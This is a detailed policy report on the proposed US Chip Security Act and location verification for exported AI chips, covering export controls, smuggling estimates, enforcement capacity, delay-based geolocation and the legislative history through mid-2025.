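# Location Verification for AI Chips in US Legislation, 2025–2026: The Technology, the Bills and the Resistance

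## Export controls, chip smuggling and the path of a US bill

Location verification is any method of checking that an exported computer chip is in the place stated by its seller or on its export licence. The United States Congress has been considering it for artificial intelligence (AI) chips since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House counterpart. The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to use technical measures that detect when a chip is somewhere it should not be. Nvidia (the largest designer of such chips), several trade associations and the Chinese government have resisted the idea. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law, but congressional negotiators had reportedly just agreed to include it in the annual defence package.

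The bill exists because the United States restricts where these chips may go, and smugglers have found the restrictions fairly easy to get round.

### The chips and the rules

An AI accelerator is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. Training or running an AI model is mostly the multiplication of very large grids of numbers, which splits well into parallel pieces. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia brought out in 1999 for computer games. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) traces the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when University of Toronto researchers used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell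 mount the chips in servers, and smugglers often move whole servers.

Nvidia releases its AI chips in generations. Hopper includes the H100 of 2022, the later H200, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, and Rubin follows Blackwell. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, according to a company disclosure that the research group Epoch AI uses to check its sales model. Because the generations differ so much in computing power, analysts often count chips in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's figures for individual smuggling cases imply that one B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

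The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule covering advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule required exporters to get a licence, which BIS could refuse, before sending chips above certain performance levels to China. BIS tightened and broadened the rule in October 2023.

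Since then the policy has gone back and forth. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), former National Security Council official David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December. President Trump required that a quarter of the H200 proceeds go to the United States. In January 2026 BIS formalized the change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume its maker ships to US customers. Blackwell chips remained off limits. Feith said China had received no H200s as of April 2026, and he thought Beijing's reluctance might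 explain this just as well as US strictness could.

The rules for third countries were also unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May but did not formally replace it. Feith argues that this opened a gap in which a Chinese firm could not buy Blackwells in China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could. BIS told companies on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises a broader BIS rule, effective 19 November 2026, which rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain US-related or preapproved buyers. The rule also covers chips going to data centres that rent large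 amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Unlike smuggling, renting does not move the chip, so a location check would find nothing wrong.

### How a chip gets to China

The demand stems from a shortage of Chinese-made chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), its output would have come to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate AI computing power.

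The usual smuggling route begins with a sale that is legal or looks legal. A distributor or shell company in a third country, often Malaysia, orders chips or servers. Until November 2026, the seller generally needed no licence to ship there if the buyer was not Chinese-owned. Once the goods clear customs, the buyer relabels them and sends them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the trade this way to Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and said consignments ranged from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

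Smuggling chips doesn't take much skill. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions smugglers who labelled shipments as tea or toys. CNAS thinks two methods account for most large-scale smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or the chipmaker itself, and re-export some of the chips. The second method is harder to spot because the front company has a real data centre with chips in it.

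Inspections can fail too. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by the news site The Information into smugglers who learned that an inspector was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

Smugglers' risk mostly ends once the chips are in China, because selling them there breaks no Chinese law. The research group C4ADS (2026) used public records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, far less than the estimates below, and C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

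### How many chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told a House hearing in February 2026 that "yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on", according to the news report *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. There is little doubt that smuggling happens, but the quantity is less certain.

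The best guess in CNAS (2023) was that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. The think tank's 2025 report gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The analysts used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of each one's orders, a range of plausible values, then drew from those ranges at random many times to get a spread of totals. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about 10 per cent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired in 2024.

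The Financial Times then reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months of 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s. A full year at that pace would have brought in nearly 100,000 chips, the same order of magnitude as the CNAS median. But those months were probably unusual because the legal product was banned.

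The most thorough estimate so far is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. It is not directly comparable with the estimate of 140,000, which covers a different period and uses a different unit. For 2024 alone, counted in chips, Epoch AI's median is 169,000. Most of the remaining difference comes from adding 2025 and from the arrival of the much more powerful Blackwell chips.

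Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. In the first, it added up public allegations of chips being diverted from legitimate channels, discounted them for error, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the likely number of resellers in China by the likely volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

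That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The resale model takes its 2024 vendor numbers from CNAS, and a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also starts from the CNAS figure, so the three estimates are only partly independent. On the diversion side, two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total: the server shipments in a 2026 indictment of Supermicro employees, and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI allows for 10 to 80 per cent in its main text (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end) and acknowledges that the evidence cannot settle the question.

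In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page added a check that is independent of this evidence, an analysis of customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit, and Epoch AI claims only that the gap is "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggling. Still, the evidence as a whole points to at least tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year, and more likely hundreds of thousands.

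### A dozen officers abroad

The US government finds out where exported chips have gone mainly by sending someone to look. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this an end-use check, and export control officers at US embassies and consulates conduct most of these checks. The BIS page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven such positions worldwide. The officer in Singapore also covers Malaysia and Australia.

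The latest figure is hardly different. In late November 2026, *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), on the partisan conservative site RedState, relayed reporting by The Atlantic that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas. (The Atlantic reported that Commerce had moved some agents to the secretary's personal security detail, three or four at a time. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him.) *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives a higher overseas figure, describing a budget request to go from 25 officers abroad to more than 65. The 25 may include funded posts that are not yet filled, but that is a guess.

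According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and its officers abroad did about 88 per cent of them. Divided among eleven officers, that share is close to 150 checks each, or nearly three a week, covering all controlled products, not only chips. An officer can confirm only what is in the building on the day of the check.

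Limited funding is part of the enforcement problem. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that his enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and that its resources were "spread thin". CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle and asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. More officers would help, but even 65 of them could not track several hundred thousand chips, so people started asking whether the chips could report their own location.

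### Four things a chip might do

Much of the dispute over the Chip Security Act depends on the differences between four terms that people use interchangeably. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Malaysia and someone takes it to Shenzhen.

*Location verification* lets the seller or the government learn that the chip is not in Malaysia, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up's rough version, in which an H100 exchanged signals with Google data centres around the world and the response times fixed its position to within 500 kilometres.

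With *geofencing*, a chip stops working, or works less well, outside the places where it is authorised to be. In the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which Kellerman quotes, the chip would do this automatically.

A *kill switch* lets someone disable the chip remotely, wherever it is and for any reason. The familiar example is the rumoured kill switch in the F-35, an American fighter jet. European buyers worried that the US military could use it to disable their aircraft. According to Kellerman, no such switch exists, although the jet depends on software updates and maintenance that run through the United States.

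A *backdoor* is a hidden or reserved means of access that bypasses a product's normal security, and it need not involve location. For example, a manufacturer might leave a master password in a server's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Anyone who knew the password could read the owner's data or take over the machine.

A location check provides information about where a chip is, while a geofence or kill switch disables the chip, and a backdoor takes away the owner's control over who has access to it. Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the bill requires neither. Kellerman's subtitle nonetheless says that Washington wants both to track every AI chip and to be able to shut them down. The worry is understandable, because a foreign customer who accepts new firmware for one purpose has to trust someone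 else's assurance that it contains nothing for another.

### How a bill becomes law, or rides on one

A bill becomes law if the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Supporters often introduce identical or nearly identical *companion bills* in the House and Senate so that both chambers can work at once. Each bill goes to the committee in charge of its subject, which for export controls is Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. The committee can amend the text in a session called a markup and then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), the House committee advanced a slate of export-control bills in April 2026. In June, Feith was still urging the Senate committee to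 act on its own package, including the Chip Security Act.

A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Many sponsors therefore try to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The House and the Senate each write their own version. Negotiators, chiefly the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees, then reconcile them, sometimes in a formal conference and often in private talks. They can drop a provision that one chamber passed, rewrite it, or add something that was in neither text. Both chambers then vote on the compromise as a whole. A bill reported to be "in the NDAA" may be in one chamber's draft, the negotiators' compromise or the signed law, and provisions in a draft are regularly dropped before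 the law is signed.

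## How signal delay can show where a chip is, and who proposed using it (2023 to early 2025)

The early research behind the Chip Security Act was about enforcing agreed rules on AI training rather than stopping smuggling. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that nobody was training a large AI model in breach of such rules. (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time.) In his design, the firmware on each AI chip would save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of an owner's chips and check whether the training runs the owner reported could have produced those fingerprints.

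Sampling reduces the number of chips that inspectors have to examine. If a forbidden run left traces on a fraction q of the chips, an inspector who wants a probability p of finding at least one of them has to examine about log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) chips. For a run that touched a tenth of the chips, 22 inspections give a 90 per cent chance. Shavit's full formula also allows for how often chips save fingerprints and how often inspectors come. He estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations somewhere among 10 million chips would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

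Sampling fails if the owner has chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore proposed a directory of AI chips and their owners, which would start at the factory and record every resale. Inspectors would check each sampled chip's serial number, partly to make sure the owner hadn't quietly sold it. He considered remote reports but relied on inspections, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip could undermine its *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which chip is replying and what firmware it runs, made with a key held in the chip.

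### Licences on the chip

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers applied similar thinking to export controls in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by the think tank CNAS in January 2024. They wanted chips to support verification and operating licences. In verification, a chip's user makes a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, and secure hardware backs it up without exposing the user's data. An *operating licence* is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A security module in the chip would check for an up-to-date licence and block the chip from working without one.

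With operating licences, a regulator can disable a smuggled chip without finding it. The regulator declines to renew the licence of any chip it can't account for, and the chip stops working. CNAS said that on-chip governance required neither secret monitoring nor insecure "back doors". That may be so, since the licence and how it worked could be public. But even a public licence is a kill switch if a regulator can refuse to renew it, although the chip keeps working until its current licence expires.

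Under the CNAS plan, the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers better access to export markets if they built the security features. It could, for example, agree not to extend controls to new countries. CNAS pointed out that much of the technology already existed. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Early licences could come in a firmware update. Leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the chips against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

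*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a minimal licensing design intended for quicker deployment. A firmware update could add it, possibly within a year, to existing chips that have some fairly common security features.

Licences could also enforce rules unrelated to exports. Fist told Wired's Will Knight that a protocol might let a developer deploy a model only after the model had scored well enough on a safety evaluation (Knight 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*). *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion piece from May 2024, objected that such controls could let third parties monitor how people use their chips and shut AI systems down remotely. This is a fair objection to licences and usage monitoring, but it applies much less to a bare location check, which doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

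### A narrower question

In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne focused on location alone in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They distinguished finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world from confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country. The second problem is easier, and solving it is often enough for export controls. For example, an official who wants to know whether a Malaysian buyer resold its chips to China doesn't need the chips' exact location.

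IAPS presented the check as a way for a chip's owner to make a believable claim about its approximate location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) later described a similar benefit for owners, who could show that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers, which might reduce the compliance burden.

Officials would still have to decide what to do about a chip that failed the location check. They could investigate it, or the chip could lock itself. IAPS also mentioned the milder penalty of reducing the bandwidth of the chip's links to other chips, an idea from a RAND working paper on hardware-enabled governance by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so slower links would hurt a big cluster far more than a single chip.

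### Why not use GPS?

Phones find their position by satellite, usually to within a few metres. AI chips are harder to locate this way because they have no antennas and sit in metal racks inside large buildings, where satellite signals may not reach them. Even with an antenna, a chip would have to work out its own position and report it, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a receiver can't easily tell real signals from fake ones. In 2013, University of Texas researchers used fake GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without setting off any alarms on its instruments.

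Looking up the chip's internet address is easier still. Every device online has an IP address, or shares one, and databases match these addresses to places. But an address belongs to a network connection, and traffic can pass through a relay in another country, such as a virtual private network server. An IP lookup might catch a careless smuggler, but it is better as a cross-check than as proof.

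IAPS therefore favoured delay-based location verification, in which a server times a chip's reply. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* favours the same method, though GeoComply has a commercial interest because it sells location checks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing as a third way of tracking chips, alongside GPS and pings, which is a little misleading because a geofence relies on another method to locate the chip.

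### The protocol

IAPS left many details of the protocol open. An unsigned paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, fills in some of them, drawing on interviews with seven academics. Put together, the two describe a procedure like this:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker gives the chip a private key, which should never leave it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signature, but only the private key can make one. A registry records the chip's owner and declared site.
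2. Once the chip is running, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends it a challenge, which is a random number that the server has never used before. The server notes the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared or recorded the reply earlier. If the system uses full attestation, the signed reply also states which firmware the chip is running.
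4. The server notes when the reply arrives, checks the signature and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.
5. The operator draws a circle of that radius around the server and compares it with the declared site. If the site is inside the circle and no restricted territory is, the chip passes. Otherwise the operator measures again, tries other servers, and eventually asks the owner for an explanation.

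An AI chip generally can't handle network traffic itself, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay its messages. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, says this processor must only relay signed messages and never be able to produce them. The chip's owner also has to cooperate, because most company firewalls block unexpected messages from outside.

Each server would typically take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the shortest, which comes closest to the time that distance alone requires. An average would be worse because it would include delays from temporary network congestion.

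### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let d be the distance from the server to the chip, v the signal speed and t the round-trip time. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so t can't be less than 2d / v. Rearranged, this gives the limit that the whole method uses:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Every millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows another 100 km of distance in fibre. This includes any time the chip spends signing the reply.

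IAPS writes the same limit as D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way time. To measure one-way time directly, the operator would need two closely synchronized clocks, one of them controlled by the person under suspicion, whereas timing a round trip requires only the server's clock. According to the unsigned paper, halving the round-trip time assumes the network is equally fast in both directions. A best estimate of the distance does need that assumption, but the upper limit doesn't, because neither leg can take less than d / v even if one is slower than the other.

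Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, because no reply can arrive before light could have covered the distance. Internet traffic waits in queues, passes through equipment and rarely takes the straightest route, sometimes making enormous detours. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. These delays make the circle larger, as does deliberately holding up the reply. As Grunewald explained to Transformer, a quick enough reply rules out every place farther away.

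Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore in 6 ms. If the signal travels at fibre speed, 200 km per millisecond, the chip is within 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 km of Singapore. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 900 km. The table gives approximate distances and the shortest possible round trips.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip at light speed in a vacuum |
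|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Guangzhou | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

The 6 ms reply took twice the minimum for Kuala Lumpur, which is normal on a real network. It still came far too quickly for the chip to be in Guangzhou or Sanya, so the chip passes. The test does not prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because the 600 km circle also includes Singapore and a large part of Sumatra. A buyer who had moved the chip to that part of Indonesia could pass the same test.

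If the reply took 30 ms instead, the circle would reach 3,000 km and include Guangzhou. The chip might be there, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection, and the operator couldn't tell which from this reply alone.

### Fibre speed or light speed?

The test can use either the speed of light in fibre or the speed of light in a vacuum. The fibre figure is based on the assumption that the message travelled through fibre, and some links are faster. No signal can exceed the vacuum figure, but using it widens the circles by half, so a larger number of honest owners fail the test.

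An example from IAPS, based on measured ping times, shows why the assumed signal speed matters. A round trip between a server in Osaka and a data centre in Tokyo takes 9.33 ms. At the speed of light in fibre, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, just short of the nearest corner of China, where it borders Russia and North Korea. The round trip to a chip in Shanghai takes 48.48 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, so the operator can't rule out China and ought to investigate. The method works at fibre speed, but at the speed of light in a vacuum the Tokyo limit rises to 1,400 km. Shanghai is slightly closer to Osaka than that, so the chip in Tokyo would also fail, even though it isn't in China.

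After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought the stricter limit might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases. A server in Tokyo would fix this case, but IAPS had left one out for the sake of the exercise. It thought several dozen servers at most would be enough to cover the world, most of them near restricted countries.

Another remedy is calibration. The servers ping one another, and since the operator knows where they all are, it can learn how delay relates to distance in each region. In the version the unsigned paper recommends, the operator draws a curve that about 95 per cent of the observed distances fall below. This makes the circles smaller and more useful, but a chip can sometimes lie outside its circle, so the paper recommends comparing readings over hours or days before flagging it.

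Several servers around a chip can narrow its position further, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles. The unsigned paper cites one experiment that located devices in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another in the United States that reached similar precision with 450. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). If signals travel at fibre speed, a single server could guarantee that accuracy only if the reply came within 0.8 ms. The figure is plausible for a chip that is near a server or surrounded by many, but the method does not achieve it in general.

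### Near the border

A server can confirm that a chip is outside restricted territory only if the chip's reply arrives sooner than any reply from that territory could. If the nearest restricted territory is a distance B from the server and the signal travels at speed v, the cut-off is 2B / v. In fibre, a server in Singapore has a comfortable cut-off of 20 ms because the nearest part of China, Hainan, is so far away. For a server in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, the cut-off is only 1.4 ms.

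Lang Son is a Vietnamese town about 130 km from Hanoi and some 15 km from the Chinese border. Over a perfect fibre connection, a chip there could answer a signal from Hanoi in 1.3 ms, and a chip just over the border would take perhaps 0.2 ms longer. Ordinary network delay is much greater than that difference. If the Lang Son chip answers in 4 ms, with about as much excess delay as in the Kuala Lumpur example, the circle has a radius of 400 km and includes Nanning, a Chinese city of several million people. A chip in Nanning could also answer in 4 ms, so no formula can tell the two apart from that response time alone.

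*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* calculates its cut-off from the distance between the chip and the border, using the speed of light in a vacuum. This is nearly correct when the server is very close to the chip. In general, though, the calculation should use the distance from the server to the border, because only the server measures time.

Borders other than China's can also be difficult. IAPS mentions Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. More servers would help in such places, especially in the same data centre or city as the chip. The unsigned paper also suggests adding satellite positioning there, using signals the receiver can authenticate, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. The owner would then have to install an antenna.

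### What the method takes for granted

The timing locates the key that signed the reply, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls location attestation on the chip technically straightforward and treats protecting the private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could make another chip pass for the first. Much the same concern led Shavit to include inspectors in his 2023 proposal. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. They matched chips correctly up to 100 per cent of the time, but only in small-scale tests.

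The operator also has to trust the landmark servers. If one is not where the operator thinks it is, or reports false times, the circles calculated from it are unreliable. The unsigned paper recommends a calculation that stays accurate when some servers are faulty or compromised. IAPS points out that servers inside restricted countries would give more precise readings but would also be the easiest for those countries' governments to reach.

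The chip also has to be switched on and connected to the internet. A chip stored in a warehouse can't respond, and neither can one in a secure facility that is kept offline. The check can't distinguish these from a smuggled chip that never goes online. Smugglers can therefore evade it easily unless a failure to respond is treated as suspicious, in which case honest owners need some way to explain it. Under the unsigned paper's proposal, owners would report events such as resale and decommissioning, which brings back the kind of record-keeping that Shavit had proposed.

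IAPS did not claim that the method would stop everyone. Borrowing categories from CNAS, it distinguished firms that fear discovery, firms that will spend money to cheat quietly, and states that don't mind getting caught. It expected location checks to deter the first group and probably the second, while for the third they would mostly raise costs. Brass and Aarne compared the checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. With so few officers abroad, that is a reasonable argument, provided that someone follows up the chips that fail. (Later demonstrations and cost estimates put these expectations to the test.)

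### Location as part of a larger plan

Some of the same researchers were also designing a more ambitious system. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wanted AI accelerators to include hardware that could support international governance of AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the design as a tamper-proof enclosure containing a second processor, which checks claims about how the chip is used and can enforce rules on it. Its listed uses include checking or restricting the chip's approximate location and limiting training. If such hardware worked, location might matter less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that locating chips may be unnecessary if they can be governed remotely.

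In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* proposed tying hardware mechanisms to the conditions of export licences. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, knowing where they are and keeping them away from terrorists and rogue states. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

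Under their plan, sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the recipient, trusted buyers would report every resale or move, and more officers would visit data centres. Firmware would also let a chip measure signal delays from several landmarks and estimate its location to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which they considered enough to tell whether it was in the right country. If it wasn't, geofencing would take effect. They also proposed periodic licences, lists of approved chips that each chip could connect to, and sensors that would react to tampering or prolonged movement.

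Hendrycks and colleagues combined reporting and disabling in one package, whereas IAPS had treated the location check as useful by itself. Disabling requires a much more reliable location check than reporting does. If a check wrongly flags a chip in Lang Son, someone has to make a phone call, but if the chip automatically disables itself based on the same reading, a legitimate customer's data centre stops working. The unsigned protocol paper is more cautious and would allow automatic throttling or deactivation only after thorough testing of the location system.

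*Superintelligence Strategy* presented firmware as a supplement to export controls, not a replacement. It predicted that firmware would reduce the number of working chips smugglers could deliver, but did not promise perfect security. It classed adding geolocation to chip firmware as a "tame" technical problem, with clear criteria for success, and enforcing export controls as a "wicked" one that no purely technical fix can settle. Within two months, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, was planning legislation that paired location tracking with a lock on the chip's start-up.

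## The Chip Security Act is introduced (January to June 2025)

Foster's plan came amid wider alarm in Congress about Chinese AI. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before it answers). DeepSeek's chatbot soon overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in US app stores. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee on 8 April that R1 competed well with leading American models at a lower cost. He called its launch a "Sputnik moment", according to Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript* (2025). Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that the United States was lucky not to have to worry about such a surprise yet.

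R1 could have been used to argue against chip controls, because if DeepSeek had caught up by using its chips more efficiently, limiting China's supply would achieve less than US officials had hoped. In March, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) warned against attributing DeepSeek's success to theft and propaganda, because the company had made real breakthroughs of its own (quoted in Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). But at the April hearing Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, emphasised reports that DeepSeek had used American chips, including some that the Commerce Department had banned from sale to Chinese companies. If those reports were right, one remedy was to enforce the export controls better.

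### DeepSeek's 60,000 chips

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates competition with China but can't send bills to the House floor. On 16 April it published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which accused DeepSeek of spying, censorship and copying US models, and also looked at its hardware. The analytics firm SemiAnalysis, the source of the report's chip figures, estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100.

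DeepSeek could have acquired most of these chips legally. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market. It could sell the H800 there until BIS tightened its rule in October 2023, and the H20 until April 2025. The committee also reported that High-Flyer, an investment firm with the same founder as DeepSeek, had a supercomputer with 10,000 A100s. These may be the A100s in the estimate, and High-Flyer probably had them before the controls began. The H100s, a sixth of the total, are therefore the clearest sign of smuggling.

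The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted". That phrase was accurate, but the government had told Nvidia only the day before that H20 sales to China would need a licence. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), which announced the report, went further and suggested that DeepSeek might have obtained more than 60,000 chips by circumventing export controls. The committee's own breakdown doesn't support a number close to that high.

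Other evidence came mostly from Singapore. Police there had raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people. According to the committee, prosecutors charged three of them over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Reuters described the case more cautiously, as fraud involving servers that "may have contained Nvidia chips". The committee also pointed out that Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales on paper, while chips shipped there brought in less than 2 per cent of its revenue. That gap might indicate diversion, but a company can also place an order from a Singapore office and have the goods delivered somewhere else.

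Nvidia responded that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". The committee made ten recommendations on export controls and related risks, including more money for BIS and rewards for whistleblowers. The eighth was that BIS should make on-chip location verification a condition of export licences where the risk of diversion to China was high.

### The country caps go

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also ended that spring. The rule would have capped chip sales to most countries, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners, according to The Hill's *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip exports* (2025). Nvidia and Microsoft had both urged Trump to loosen it. On 7 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Six days later, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission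 of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule. It promised a replacement but, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted, gave no timetable.

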